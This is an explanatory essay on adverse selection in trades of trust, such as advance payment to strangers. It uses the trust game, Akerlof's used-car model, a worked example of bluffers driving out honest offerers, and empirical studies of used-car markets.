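# Adverse selection in trades of trust: when good-faith parties cannot separate themselves from bluffers

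## Offers of cooperation from strangers of unknown type

In a trade of trust, one side commits first and depends on the other to perform afterwards. Paying in advance is a common example. A stranger advertises a French bulldog puppy online, asks for $600 now and promises to deliver the dog next week. Some people who place such advertisements breed dogs and will deliver, while others have no dog and will keep the money. The buyer must decide before anything arrives, and sees the same photographs and the same promise from both. Economists call this problem adverse selection, the tendency of given terms to attract the worse types and keep out the better ones. George Akerlof made it famous in 1970 with an argument about used cars.

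The $600 figure is realistic. It is the median loss in the 1,632 reports of online pet scams that the Better Business Bureau's *Pet scams update* gives for January to September 2025. Other goods and services carry the same risk. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, counts 56,478 complaints of non-payment/non-delivery fraud for the year, with losses of $503 million, or roughly $8,900 a complaint. The category also includes sellers who ship first and are never paid, so the risk falls on whoever moves first. Because these figures cover only complaints, they don't show how many strangers keep their word.

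### The trust game

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, has a standard model of this exchange called the trust game. Arce's *Taking corporate culture seriously* credits it to the economist David Kreps, who wrote about it in 1990. The truster must commit first and can lose by it, while the offerer proposes the deal and promises to perform. (Other writers call them buyer and seller, investor and trustee, or first and second mover.) If the truster refuses the deal, the game ends. If she accepts, the offerer either performs or does not, and she has no further move.

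Suppose the puppy is worth $1,000 to the buyer, and giving it up and delivering it costs the breeder $350. The payoffs are then as follows.

| What happens | Buyer (truster) | Seller (offerer) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | +$400 | +$250 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the money | −$600 | +$600 |

Refusal leaves both at zero because gains and losses are measured from that point. *Adverse Selection*, a chapter of a game theory textbook (Rasmusen 2005), treats this choice of baseline as notation, not as a substantive assumption. A buyer who knows another good breeder down the road has a better alternative than a buyer who knows none, but that difference is counted in how much more she values this puppy than her alternative. The stake is the amount she could gain or lose in one round of dealing, in this case a gain of $400 or a loss of $600.

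Once the money has arrived, a seller who cares only about money will keep it without delivering, because that earns $600 and delivering earns $250. A buyer who expects this refuses to buy, so both gain nothing, although a completed sale would have gained them $650 in total. Masuda and Nakamura (2012), in *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game*, also find that the buyer does not buy when the two meet only once in an online marketplace and have no reputations to consult.

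*Honesty in the City* (Dufwenberg, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) studies the game in Mexico City's taxi market. A research assistant flagged down cabs, asked each driver to carry a CD to a friend about six miles away, explained that the friend had no money, and paid the fare up front. In the game, the driver names a price and the passenger accepts, haggles or walks away. If the passenger walks away, both get zero. The drivers were self-employed, and the city had some 102,000 licensed taxis, so a driver who kept the fare and threw away the CD was very unlikely to meet that customer again.

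### One offer, two types

The backward reasoning assumes that every seller cares only about money. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, drop that assumption by adding to the second mover's payoff a term for other motives, such as a norm the person has internalized. In the puppy sale, the seller gains $350 more by keeping the money than by delivering. If his discomfort at cheating is equivalent to losing more than $350, he delivers, and if it is equivalent to losing less, he does not. Discomfort equivalent to losing $400 leads him to the same choice as discomfort equivalent to losing $4,000, so Güth and colleagues need only two types.

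A good-faith party, or honest party, is an offerer who will perform if the truster accepts. A bluffer makes the same promise but will not perform. An offerer's "type" is which of the two they are, and it is hidden from the truster. The reasons behind it matter little to the truster. A bluffer may lack scruples or may lack the means to perform, and a good-faith party may act from conscience or from fear of what the neighbours would think. Game theorists represent the truster's uncertainty by adding an imaginary move before the game, in which "nature" draws the offerer's type at random. The offerer learns the result, but the truster knows only the odds.

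The buyer sees the same offer from a real breeder and a bluffer because the bluffer copies the real breeder's price, photographs and tone. He earns nothing unless she accepts, and any detail that a real breeder would not have included could lose him the sale. He can easily make the same promise because he does not plan to keep it.

The seller's plan is still a definite fact on the day he takes the money, whether or not anybody can see it. Ayres and Klass (2004), in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, a study of how American law treats insincere promises, quote the English judge Lord Bowen, who held in 1885 that what a person intends is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

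### Hidden type and hidden action

Moral hazard is the temptation of any type of party to behave worse once a deal is made. It can leave a buyer as disappointed as adverse selection does, but the mechanism differs. The puppy advertisement is a case of adverse selection, since some sellers have a dog and mean to send it and others do not. Moral hazard arises if a homeowner pays a roofer in full before the work starts. Any roofer, even a conscientious one, could then save money by leaving out a layer that the tiles will cover. The homeowner's problem comes from the terms of the deal rather than the choice of roofer.

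Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, gives the simplest form of the roofer's problem. A seller can spend *e* on effort, which makes the product work. A buyer would pay 1 for a working product and nothing for a faulty one, but cannot check before paying. The effort is worth making as long as *e* is less than 1. Yet whatever the buyer believes, the seller does better by saving *e*, because he has the money by the time the fault shows. The seller has no hidden type. Cabral describes the difference as expecting someone to "do something" versus believing someone to "be something". Rasmusen says that moral hazard models treat agents as alike and focus on how they will act, whereas adverse selection models focus on which deals agents will enter when they differ and know how they differ before agreeing to anything.

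The main problem in one-off trades between strangers is adverse selection. The buyer can work out how tempting it is to keep $600, since the sum is the same for every seller, but not which sellers will give in. She can only accept or refuse, and nothing she does afterwards will change the seller's conduct. Demanding payment in advance tempts sellers who have already advertised, and it also influences who advertises in the first place.

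Adverse selection and moral hazard can overlap. Suppose a breeder would feel as bad about cheating a buyer as about losing $500. When he advertises a dog, delivering it would cost him $350, so he is a good-faith party. After the buyer has paid him $600, a second customer bids so much for the dog that delivering it to the first would now cost him $800. He sells it to the second customer and keeps both payments. This looks like moral hazard, because he promised honestly and broke his word when the temptation grew. But a breeder who would feel as bad about cheating as about losing $900 would have kept his promise, and that hidden difference between the two breeders already existed when they advertised. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) models this overlap with a patient player who gains from betraying his partners whatever his type, but who alone knows how much he gains. Cabral acknowledges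 that many models of reputation contain both hidden actions and hidden information, and classifies each by its main driver. A workable rule for trades of trust is to define an offerer's type by what he would do under the terms at the time of the offer, and to count later changes of heart as moral hazard.

Courts use much the same rule. A person who makes a promise with no intention of keeping it commits promissory fraud, while a person who means it and later changes their mind has only breached a contract. *The promise is the lie*, a guide for litigators in the Daily Journal, states that the lie must have existed at the moment of the promise. Of the two, only fraud can bring punitive damages. The plaintiff has to argue about the defendant's type after the promise has been broken, and the breach alone will not prove fraud. The FBI's category, by contrast, depends on whether the goods arrived,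 so it can count bluffers together with honest sellers who gave way to temptation.

Ayres and Klass point out that a person can lack an intention to perform without intending *not* to perform, a distinction they find courts almost always overlook. She may plan to perform only if some condition holds, or she may have no intention either way. For example, a breeder might take ten deposits on an unborn litter without thinking about what happens if only six puppies arrive. Dividing offerers into two types is therefore a simplification, and it fits best when they have already decided whether to perform.

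### Equilibrium, pooling and separating

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, such that nobody would do better by changing only their own plan. When types are hidden, the good-faith party and the bluffer each need a plan. The truster's expectations must also match the offers those plans produce, so she cannot believe that most advertisers are honest if most are not.

An outcome is an equilibrium if no party would gain by changing only their own choice. In a single sale between two people who care only for money, it is an equilibrium for the buyer to refuse when the seller would have kept the payment. If the buyer accepted instead, she would lose $600. If the seller resolved to deliver, he would gain nothing, because the buyer is not paying him. Payment followed by delivery is not an equilibrium, because the seller could keep the money and be $350 better off. An equilibrium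 need not be good for anyone, as the buyer's refusal shows, and it does not always predict what people will do. Arce points out that the trust game is well known precisely because people in experiments do not play it as the theory predicts.

Rasmusen calls an equilibrium pooling if all types follow the same strategy, and separating otherwise. When breeders and bluffers post identical advertisements, they pool, and the buyer learns nothing about a seller's type from reading one. They also pool if both types stay out of the market. In a separating equilibrium, the seller's behavior reveals their type. For example, if every breeder let buyers visit the litter before paying, and no bluffer did, a buyer could learn the seller's type by asking for a visit. If only some bluffers copy the breeders, an offer makes it more likely that the seller is a breeder but does not prove it; Rasmusen's names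 for this case include "semi-separating". A single game may have several equilibria, some pooling and some separating, so the payoffs alone do not always determine which outcome the parties will reach.

### Population share and pool share

The population share *q* is the fraction of good-faith parties among everyone who could make an offer. The pool share *p* is the fraction among those who actually make an offer on given terms. Güth and colleagues draw their second mover at random from the whole population, so their uninformed truster faces a trustworthy partner with probability *q*. Strangers choose whether to make an offer, so *p* can differ from *q*.

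A hypothetical town of 1,000 adults shows how far *p* can fall below *q*. If 950 of them would deliver a puppy they had promised and 50 would not, *q* is 0.95. This month 20 of the honest residents have puppies to sell and advertise them. 30 of the dishonest residents advertise too, since they can do so without having any puppies. Of the 50 advertisers, 20 are honest, so *p* is 0.4. If each bluffer places three advertisements and each honest seller one, *q* is still 0.95, but a buyer who picks an advertisement at random finds an honest seller only about 18 per cent of the time.

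The market for new crypto-tokens is close to one in which anyone can make an offer. The buyer pays first and relies on being able to sell the token later, but the creator may have written code that prevents selling, which traders call a honeypot. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) covers 17,194 tokens launched on the Ethereum blockchain between 10 October and 2 December 2024, about 88 per cent of which blocked selling at some stage. The other 12 per cent is only a rough estimate of *p*, the share of offers made in good faith, because the creator of a token that never blocked selling may still have taken the funds, and one person may have created several of the tokens.

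The figures for puppies are less certain. According to AARP's *Pet Scams*, the Better Business Bureau estimates that 80 per cent of sponsored search links for pet sales may be fraudulent. CFJC Today's *80% of online pet ads may be fake says B.C. business bureau* (2025) reports that the bureau applies the figure, as an upper limit, to online pet advertisements in general, a much wider claim. Even the narrower claim would put *p* near 0.2 for those links, though hardly anyone would suppose that four in five potential puppy sellers are thieves.

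The gap between *p* and *q* does not appear everywhere. When Dufwenberg and colleagues returned to Mexico City in 2022, their assistants hailed 32 street taxis and all 32 drivers delivered. Passengers could by then track their drivers through Uber and similar services, which might have left untrustworthy drivers concentrated in the anonymous street taxis, with *p* for street taxis below *q* for drivers at large. The result does not support that hypothesis, but the sample is small, and a pool with as many as 9 per cent bluffers would still produce 32 deliveries in a row about one time in twenty. If the terms put off bluffers more than honest parties, *p* would be higher than *q*.

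The gap between *p* and *q* is central to this subject. A truster's experience with neighbours and colleagues is at best a guide to *q*, but her decision depends on *p*, the chance that the offer in front of her is honest. She must compare *p* with the trust threshold, the lowest share of honest offers in the pool at which accepting is better than refusing. Changing the price, or who pays when, may change who makes offers without changing anyone's character. This raises the questions of when honest offers survive among bluffs and what, if anything, could distinguish the two before the truster has to commit.

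## How bluffers drive out good-faith offers

A truster who suspects that some offers are bluffs can protect herself by paying less. But the lower price applies to everyone, and honest parties have more reason than bluffers to refuse it because they must bear the cost of performing. If enough of them withdraw, bluffers make up a larger share of the remaining offers than she assumed, and she has to cut the price again. Akerlof described this process for used cars, where it can occur even if nobody lies.

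### Akerlof's used cars

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof imagines two groups of people, one of which owns all the cars. Car quality, *x*, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 3/2 of *x* to a member of the other group, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Only the owner knows a car's quality, so all cars sell at a single price, which Akerlof calls *p* and which is unrelated to the pool share.

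An owner sells only if the price is at least as high as his car's quality. At any price *p* up to 2, the cars on sale have qualities between 0 and *p*, with an average of *p*/2. The average car on sale is therefore worth 3/2 × *p*/2, or three-quarters of *p*, to a buyer. Raising the price brings in better cars, but their average value to a buyer is still only three-quarters of the price. Above a price of 2, every owner sells, and the buyer would pay more than 2 for a car worth 1.5 to her on average, so no cars trade at any price.

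The same result follows step by step if buyers start by assuming that every car is for sale. Average quality is then 1, and they offer 1.5. Owners of the best quarter of cars, whose quality is above 1.5, keep them. Average quality on sale falls to 0.75, which is worth 1.125 to a buyer. At that price more owners withdraw, and the average car on sale is worth about 0.84 to a buyer. The price falls by a quarter each round and can settle only at zero. In this process, called unravelling, worse terms drive out good-faith parties, and the worse pool that remains leads to still worse terms.

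The market fails because owners know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. If both were equally uncertain, each owner would value his car at the average, 1, and each buyer would value it at 1.5. Every car could then sell at a price in between, for a gain of half a unit per car.

Akerlof counts two costs of dishonesty: the money that cheated buyers lose, and the honest business that never takes place because people who pass off bad wares as good have driven it away. In his example no cars are sold, so no buyers are cheated, and the whole cost is the lost trade, worth half a unit per car. Complaint counts such as the FBI's therefore measure only the first cost, which can fall while the second rises. Complaints may fall because sellers have become more honest or because buyers have stopped buying.

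One of Akerlof's illustrations is lending, a trade of trust in which the lender depends on the borrower to repay. He notes that large Indian banks had prime rates of 6 to 10 per cent at the time, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 per cent. He argues that somebody who borrowed at the bank's rate and lent in the village at slightly less than the moneylender's rate would lose money, because he would attract the borrowers whom the moneylender, who knew everyone's character, had turned away. Akerlof does not test this interpretation, and a monopoly over village credit could also keep rates high.

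### From cars to promises

A low enough price will keep the owner of a bad car out of the market, because he gives up a car when he sells. A bluffer gives up nothing, so he gains from any payment above zero, and no price cut will remove him from the pool.

Suppose 1,000 people could make an offer, and a fraction *q* of them are honest. Performance is worth *V* = 100 to a truster. Honest parties differ only in their cost of performing, which is spread evenly from 0 to *C* = 80. Bluffers deliver nothing and always offer. Trusters pay in advance and compete with one another, so they bid up the payment, *w*, until they break even on average. This means *w* = *pV*, where *p* is again the pool share, the fraction of honest parties among those who offer.

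An honest party makes an offer only if the payment covers his cost. As long as *w* is below 80, the fraction of honest parties who offer is *w*/*C*. Honest offers then make up *qw*/*C* of the 1,000 people and bluffs make up 1 − *q*, so the pool share is

*p* = (*qw*/*C*) / (*qw*/*C* + 1 − *q*).

Since *w* = *pV*, multiplying this by *V* gives an equation with *w* on both sides. Dividing both sides by *w* and rearranging leaves

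*w* = *V* − *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

The fraction (1 − *q*)/*q* is the number of bluffers per honest party. The payment is the full value of performance minus a deduction that grows with that number and with the highest cost of performing.

The outcome depends on *q*. If *q* is at least *C*/*V*, here 0.8, trusters can pay 100*q* even with everyone in the pool. That covers the highest cost of 80, so every honest party stays and the formula is not needed. If *q* is between 4/9 and 0.8, some honest parties leave and the formula gives the payment. The payment reaches zero when *q* is 4/9, which is *C*/(*V* + *C*), and no trade survives at or below that share.

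| Population share *q* | Payment *w* | Honest parties who still offer | Gain from trade per honest party (at most 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 100% | 60 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 100% | 60 |
| 0.7 | 65.7 | 82% | 55.2 |
| 0.6 | 46.7 | 58% | 44.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 25% | 22.5 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 | 3% | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last column shows the total gain per honest party, counting those who have left. The total gain is the value of all the performance delivered minus its cost. With full trade, the gain per honest party is 60, because performance is worth 100 and costs 40 on average.

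If *q* = 0.6, there are 600 honest parties and 400 bluffers. If everyone offers, trusters pay 60. The 150 honest parties whose costs exceed 60 would lose by performing, so they leave. The pool now holds 450 honest parties and 400 bluffers, so 52.9 per cent are honest and the payment drops to 52.9. About 53 more honest parties leave, and the payment drops to 49.8. The steps get smaller until the payment settles at 46.7. The unravelling is only partial, since 350 of the original 600 honest parties, or 58 per cent, remain alongside all 400 bluffers.

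Honest parties with the highest cost of performing leave first. Someone with a cost of 75 leaves as soon as the payment is 60, while someone with a cost of 10 never leaves. High-cost parties need not be worse at what they do, since they may be paying for better materials or giving up a better use of their time. In this model, their departure harms the truster only because it makes bluffers a larger part of the pool. If costlier performance were also better, the truster would lose that extra quality too, as the buyer does with Akerlof's cars.

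The honest parties end up paying for the bluffers. At a payment of 46.7, a truster gains 53.3 from an honest party and loses 46.7 to a bluffer. Across the pool, the 350 gains and the 400 losses each total about 18,700, so the trusters as a group break even. The bluffers keep about 18,700, while the 350 honest parties, who produce everything of value in this market, keep less than half as much, about 8,200. The 250 honest parties who left would have created about 9,200 more, a quarter of all possible gains.

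At *q* = 0.4 the process doesn't stop. Trusters begin by offering 40, and half of the 400 honest parties leave. The remaining 200 share the pool with 600 bluffers, so the payment falls to 25. As more honest parties leave, it falls to 17.2, then 12.6, and on towards zero. The market loses the entire surplus, which averages 60 per honest party and totals 24,000. The bluffers earn nothing either, and no truster loses money.

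Whether a single truster can restart a dead market by offering a higher payment depends on *q*, the share of honest parties. With 600 honest parties and a going payment of zero, a truster who offered 10 would attract the 75 honest parties with costs below 10, along with all 400 bluffers. An offer from that pool is worth 15.8 on average, so she would profit, and rivals would bid the payment up to 46.7. With 400 honest parties, the same bid would attract 50 of them and 600 bluffers. The average offer would then be worth only 7.7, so she would lose money. When *q* is below 4/9, no truster can revive trade by paying more, even though everyone knows that hundreds of honest parties would perform.

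The decline also speeds up as *q* falls. While all honest parties stay, a fall of one percentage point in *q* lowers the payment by 1. The same fall lowers it by about 1.25 just below *q* = 0.8 and by more than 3 near 0.5. A modest inflow of bluffers can therefore barely affect one market and end trade in another. The effect depends heavily on how costly performance is relative to its value. If the highest cost were 20 instead of 80, all honest parties would stay down to *q* = 0.2, and trade would end only when *q* fell to one in six.

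These figures rest on strong assumptions: trusters know *q*, offers cost nothing to make, and nobody can tell one offerer from another. If each offer cost something to make, bluffers would drop out once the payment fell far enough, which would slow or stop the decline.

### The penalty for seeming well informed

Of the 600 honest parties, 250 left the pool because each knew that performing would cost him more than the payment. Suppose instead that none of the 600 knew his cost, but each would keep his word whatever it was. Each would expect the average cost, 40. At a payment of 60, all 600 would offer, the pool share would be 0.6, and the payment would stay at 60. Each honest party would gain 20 on average. When they know their costs and the payment is 46.7, the average gain across all 600, including those who leave and earn nothing, is 13.6.

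Honest parties would benefit as a group from not knowing their costs, but each has a reason to find out. If the payment is 60, an honest party who secretly works out his cost before offering can stay away when it exceeds 60, which raises his average gain from 20 to 22.5. Once trusters expect all honest parties to do this, the payment falls to 46.7. At that payment, checking raises an honest party's average gain from 6.7 to 13.6, so the benefit of checking grows from 2.5 to 6.9.

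Pavan and Tirole (2025), in *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It*, analyse the general form of this mechanism and call the bad outcome an expectation trap. One player secretly decides how much to learn about what a deal is worth, then decides whether to propose it to the other. Suppose that learning more would make the first player propose less often. If the second player presumes that the first is well informed, a proposal is then bad news, and the second player responds more harshly. The harsher response makes learning more valuable to the first player, who therefore has more reason to become well informed, as the second player suspected.

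In Pavan and Tirole's numerical example, a seller's asset is worth between 0 and 1 to him, with every value equally likely, and 0.25 more to buyers. The seller chooses his probability of learning the true value, and a higher probability costs him more. Two equilibria have a price above 0.5, the average value to the seller. In the first, he learns the value about 48 per cent of the time and the price is about 0.69. In the second, he learns it about 88 per cent of the time and the price is about 0.58. His overall payoff works out to roughly 0.70 in the first and 0.62 in the second. He spends about 0.03 more on information in the second, which accounts for less than half of the 0.08 difference. Pavan and Tirole also prove that a seller can be stuck in the worse equilibrium even when information is free.

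The example with 1,000 offerers has the same feature. If working out one's cost takes effort worth 5, nobody checking and everybody checking are both equilibria, because 5 lies between 2.5 and 6.9. Honest parties average 20 in the first and 8.6 in the second. If checking is free, only the second equilibrium remains, with an average of 13.6.

An honest party may therefore not want to advertise his diligence. Pavan and Tirole find that a seller gains nothing by proving how much he has investigated, and does better if he can convince buyers that he is too busy or too dull to have looked. They call this posing as an "informational puppy dog". This advantage disappears when the gains from trade are small, because the price is then so low that an uninformed seller would not sell. Only sellers who have learned that their asset is poor make offers, and buyers already price for that, so it no longer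 matters how many sellers they think have looked.

Suspicion can stop trade even when neither side has acquired any information. Pavan and Tirole describe equilibria in which no sale takes place although both sides know that one would benefit them. The buyer does not expect an offer, so she would take one as a sign that the seller had looked into the asset and found problems, and she would bid low. The seller foresees the low bid and makes no offer. An unexpected good-faith offer faces the same difficulty.

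A seller may also influence the hidden quality of what he sells. In *Endogenous Lemon Markets*, Lichtig and Weksler (2019) let the seller secretly choose between a safe project, worth 1/2 for certain, and a gamble that is worth 1 or nothing with equal chances. Buyers value either one slightly more than he does. If buyers believed he had chosen the safe project, they would pay a little over 1/2. He would then do better to take the gamble, keep the project if it turned out to be worth 1, and sell it at that price if it turned out to be worth nothing. Buyers expect this, so in the only equilibrium he gambles and sells only failed projects. If buyers could see which project he chose, he would choose the safe one and could sell it. The share of bad offers can thus depend on how much the truster sees of what the other party did before making the offer.

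### What tests of used-car markets found

Akerlof chose cars to make the idea easy to grasp and said the example was not meant to be realistic. Economists have since tested the idea on cars and found milder effects than in his example. The simplest test compares the cars people sell with the cars they keep. *The Market for Used Cars* (Emons and Sheldon, 2002) reports that Bond compared the maintenance of pickup trucks in 1982 and 1984. He found no difference between trucks bought new and trucks bought used if they were less than ten years old, but among older trucks, those recently traded were repaired more often.

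Emons and Sheldon had better data, from 5,333 safety inspections of 1985 cars in the Swiss canton of Basle-City. The canton requires inspections at fixed intervals and, under certain conditions, when a car is sold. About 75 per cent of the cars that came in for a routine check had no defect, compared with 53 per cent of the cars in private sales and 83 per cent of those that dealers were selling. After allowing for mileage and engine type, they put the difference at 27 per cent against privately sold cars and 10 per cent in favor of dealers' cars. Dealers probably repair faults before an inspection, so their good results don't show that they were offered good cars. Only 165 of the inspections were for private sales.

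Emons and Sheldon tested for Akerlof's mechanism by looking for signs that used-car buyers regretted their purchases. A surplus of defective cars on the market is not enough to establish the mechanism, because buyers might know that a car is poor and buy it for its low price. If buyers discover hidden faults after the purchase, some will soon resell, so the chance of resale should fall the longer an owner has kept the car. Emons and Sheldon found this pattern in 1,161 periods of used-car ownership and concluded that the lemons problem exists but does not seem widespread.

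Another test uses prices. *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* (Genesove, 1993) compares two kinds of dealer at an American wholesale auction, where each car spends about a minute and a half on the block and nobody may test-drive it. Dealers who sell mainly new cars have little use for old trade-ins and send many of them to auction, good and bad, while dealers who sell only used cars keep the good ones. In Genesove's survey, new-car dealers sold 55 per cent of their 1984 trade-ins wholesale, compared with 28 per cent for used-car dealers. If bidders know this, they should pay more for an old car from a new-car dealer than for a similar one from a used-car dealer.

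Among the 893 cars in the sample, new-car dealers earned a premium of 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. For 1984 cars the premium was 17 per cent, or about $400. The survey also pointed to a premium for 1985 cars, but Genesove found no statistically significant one. In his joint test, the probability of such a pattern without adverse selection was 0.11, and he describes the evidence as weak. Still, the premium appeared among the cars where the dealers' selling habits differed most, which fits the theory.

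Adams, Hosken and Newberry, by contrast, found almost no evidence of a lemons problem in *'Vettes and Lemons on EBay*, a study of 8,332 online auctions of Chevrolet Corvettes between 2001 and 2003. They saw no sign of one when they compared the prices of new and used cars. They also looked at the bidding. Bidders who are unsure of a car's quality can learn from one another's bids, so they have reason to bid late. They also have reason to bid less against many rivals, since beating many rivals suggests that they have overestimated the car. Late bidding was no more common for used Corvettes than for new ones. Bids were about $179 lower for each additional bidder, but Adams and colleagues concluded only "maybe" on that point. The Corvette is an enthusiast's car, and its buyers may spot faults that buyers of a family saloon would miss.

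Online sellers also reveal a good deal. Lewis (2011), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, found that what sellers disclose on their eBay Motors pages has an important effect on the price. The page commits the seller to deliver the car it shows, which gives the buyer some protection. If a test finds little adverse selection in such a market, the reason may be that this protection works.

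*Beautiful Lemons* uses prices and repair rates from the American Consumer Expenditure Survey to present evidence that cars of higher visible quality may suffer more adverse selection and so have worse hidden quality. A test that averages over all cars could miss this.

The largest study, *Durables and lemons* (Blundell, Gu and colleagues, 2026), estimates the trade that adverse selection prevents, a loss Akerlof thought people overlooked. It links Danish records of every registered car from 1992 to 2009 to the income and wealth of the owners, and fits a model in which households sell to dealers who cannot see a car's exact condition. It defines the lemons penalty as the gap between the average value of all cars owned for a given length of time and the price dealers pay for those on offer. The penalty is 12 per cent of the purchase price after one year, on top of 19 per cent ordinary depreciation,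 and 6 per cent after two years. In the model, 5.3 per cent of cars are sold within a year, compared with 80.8 per cent if dealers could see quality.

The second figure depends on the assumption that selling a car is otherwise costless. When Blundell and colleagues refitted the model with visible quality and a selling cost of 5.6 per cent, it also produced few early sales, 5.8 per cent, so the timing of sales alone cannot establish hidden quality. Their better evidence comes from people who lost their jobs, whose behavior they had not used to fit either version. The version with hidden quality roughly matched how often these people sold their car or exchanged it for a much cheaper one. The version with visible quality predicted far more of these sales and exchanges than the records show, even with the selling cost.

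The Danish market survives because many owners sell for reasons unrelated to the car's quality, such as needing cash after losing income or wanting a new model. Their good cars raise the average quality on offer. When Blundell and colleagues cut the variance of lasting income shocks in their model to a quarter, fewer than 1 per cent of cars sold in the first year and the penalty exceeded 20 per cent. The same holds for promises. If each of the 600 honest parties had some outside need that made an advance payment worth 20 more to him, the highest effective cost would be 60 instead of 80. A payment of 60 would then keep them all in the market.

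All of these studies examine markets in which cars still change hands. A market that has unravelled completely has no sales to study, so this evidence leans towards the mild cases. An unlucky car buyer also loses less than a truster who meets a bluffer, because the buyer still has a car. If each of the 400 bluffers gave the truster something worth 50, she could pay 80 with everyone in the pool, and every honest party would stay. Because the bluffers give her nothing, she can pay only 60, and 250 honest parties end up leaving.

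## When accepting is still worth the risk

In the example with 600 honest parties and 400 bluffers, trade settled at a payment of 46.7. By then, more than half of the remaining offers were bluffs, yet trusters broke even. A majority of bluffers is therefore not enough reason to refuse. Whether accepting is worth the risk depends on the share of honest offers and on how much the truster could gain or lose.

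### The trust threshold

Suppose an honest offer brings the truster a gain of *G* and a bluff costs her *L*. If the pool share is *p*, accepting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and refusing is worth zero. She does better to accept when *pG* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. A truster who pays 60 for performance worth 100 gains 40 from an honest party and loses 60 to a bluffer, so her threshold is 0.6. The puppy buyer, with $400 to gain and $600 to lose, has the same threshold, because only the ratio of the two amounts matters. When a truster can lose only her advance payment, *G* + *L* is the full value of performance, and the threshold is the price divided by that value. A buyer who pays a fifth of what the thing is worth to her breaks even if one seller in five is honest.

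The sociologist James Coleman made this rule standard in the study of trust with his book *Foundations of social theory*. His 1982 paper, *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, had already compared trusting someone to placing a bet. Written as odds, the rule is that the truster should accept if the chance of winning relative to the chance of losing, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceeds the possible loss relative to the possible gain, *L*/*G*. A threshold of 0.6 means the odds must be better than 3 to 2.

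Coleman describes a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract, and later described such decisions as "the banker's usual gamble". Hambros risked £200,000 for interest and future business. If these were worth £2,000, the manager needed to be more than 99 per cent sure of repayment. Coleman also describes a farmer who baled a stranger's hay before the rain came, risking an afternoon's work for a claim on the stranger's help in some later emergency. If he valued that help as highly as the afternoon, he needed only a better than even chance that the stranger would return the favour.

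Coleman argues that trusters look for information to move their estimate of *p* well above or below the threshold. The rule also sets an upper limit on the value of this information. If the truster could learn an offerer's type for certain, she would accept every honest offer and refuse every bluff. This would save her (1 − *p*)*L* on average if she would otherwise have accepted, and earn her *pG* on average if she would otherwise have refused. With *G* = 40 and *L* = 60, knowing the type is worth 6 if *p* is 0.9 and 4 if *p* is 0.1. It is worth most, 24, at the threshold of 0.6, where accepting and refusing have the same expected payoff.

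The rule also assumes that a dollar lost matters as much as a dollar gained. If each dollar lost matters twice as much to the puppy buyer, perhaps because the $600 is her rent, her effective loss is $1,200 and her threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

### Correcting for who makes offers

A truster who knows only the population share, *q*, may accept when she should refuse. Suppose that 80 per cent of people are honest and her threshold is 0.6. If she uses *q* in the rule, she expects to gain 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20.

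But suppose only 30 per cent of honest people make this kind of offer, while every bluffer does. Honest offerers are then 24 per cent of the population and bluffers are 20 per cent, so the share of offers that come from honest people is 0.24/0.44, or about 55 per cent. Accepting loses her about 5.5 on average, so she should refuse.

The correction is easier to make with odds. The odds that an offer is honest are the odds that a person is honest, multiplied by how often honest people make such offers relative to bluffers. Here they are 4 × 0.3, or 1.2 to 1, and she needs 1.5 to 1. She would break even if honest people made the offer 37.5 per cent as often as bluffers did. She needs to estimate only this ratio, not how often either type makes the offer, and she can start by asking why an honest person would make this offer to a stranger on these terms. A bluffer always has a reason to make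 it, but a breeder with a waiting list has little reason to.

A low price does not guarantee that accepting is worth the risk, because it lowers the honest share of the pool as well as the break-even threshold. In the worked model, paying only 10 for performance worth 100 cuts the threshold to 0.1, but accepting still loses money when 400 of the 1,000 people are honest, because the honest share of the pool is then about 0.08.

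### Offers that others have refused

An offer that is still open may be a worse bet than a new one, because other people may have turned it down for good reason. Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, models a seller who visits buyers one at a time, in random order, until one accepts. No buyer knows how many others the seller has already visited. Akkar's example has two buyers and an asset that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each buyer has a private clue that is right 80 per cent of the time. The price is a fifth of what a good asset is worth, and a bad one is worth nothing, so a buyer breaks even when the chance that the asset is good is 0.2.

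Suppose each buyer accepts only if her clue is favorable. A buyer is equally likely to be first or second in line. If she is second, the seller reaches her only because the other buyer refused, which happens 20 per cent of the time with a good asset and 80 per cent of the time with a bad one. Averaged over the two positions, a good asset reaches her with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.9. The visit alone therefore lowers the chance that the asset is good from 0.5 to 0.4. If her own clue is unfavorable, the chance falls to about 0.14 and she refuses. If she knew she was first, the same clue would leave the chance at exactly 0.2, and she would be indifferent between accepting and refusing.

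The effect grows with the number of buyers. If ten buyers followed the same policy, the visit would lower the chance that the asset is good to about 0.22 before the buyer considered her own clue.

Akkar reports that regulators partly blamed this effect for the collapse of the British bank HBOS, many of whose borrowers had been rejected by better-established banks. Akerlof described the same problem for an outsider who tried to undercut the village moneylender. Offerers can also hide their history. The estate agency RE/MAX advises owners to relist a house that has been on the market too long so that the listing looks new, and credit scores in the United States and Britain mask a borrower's recent applications.

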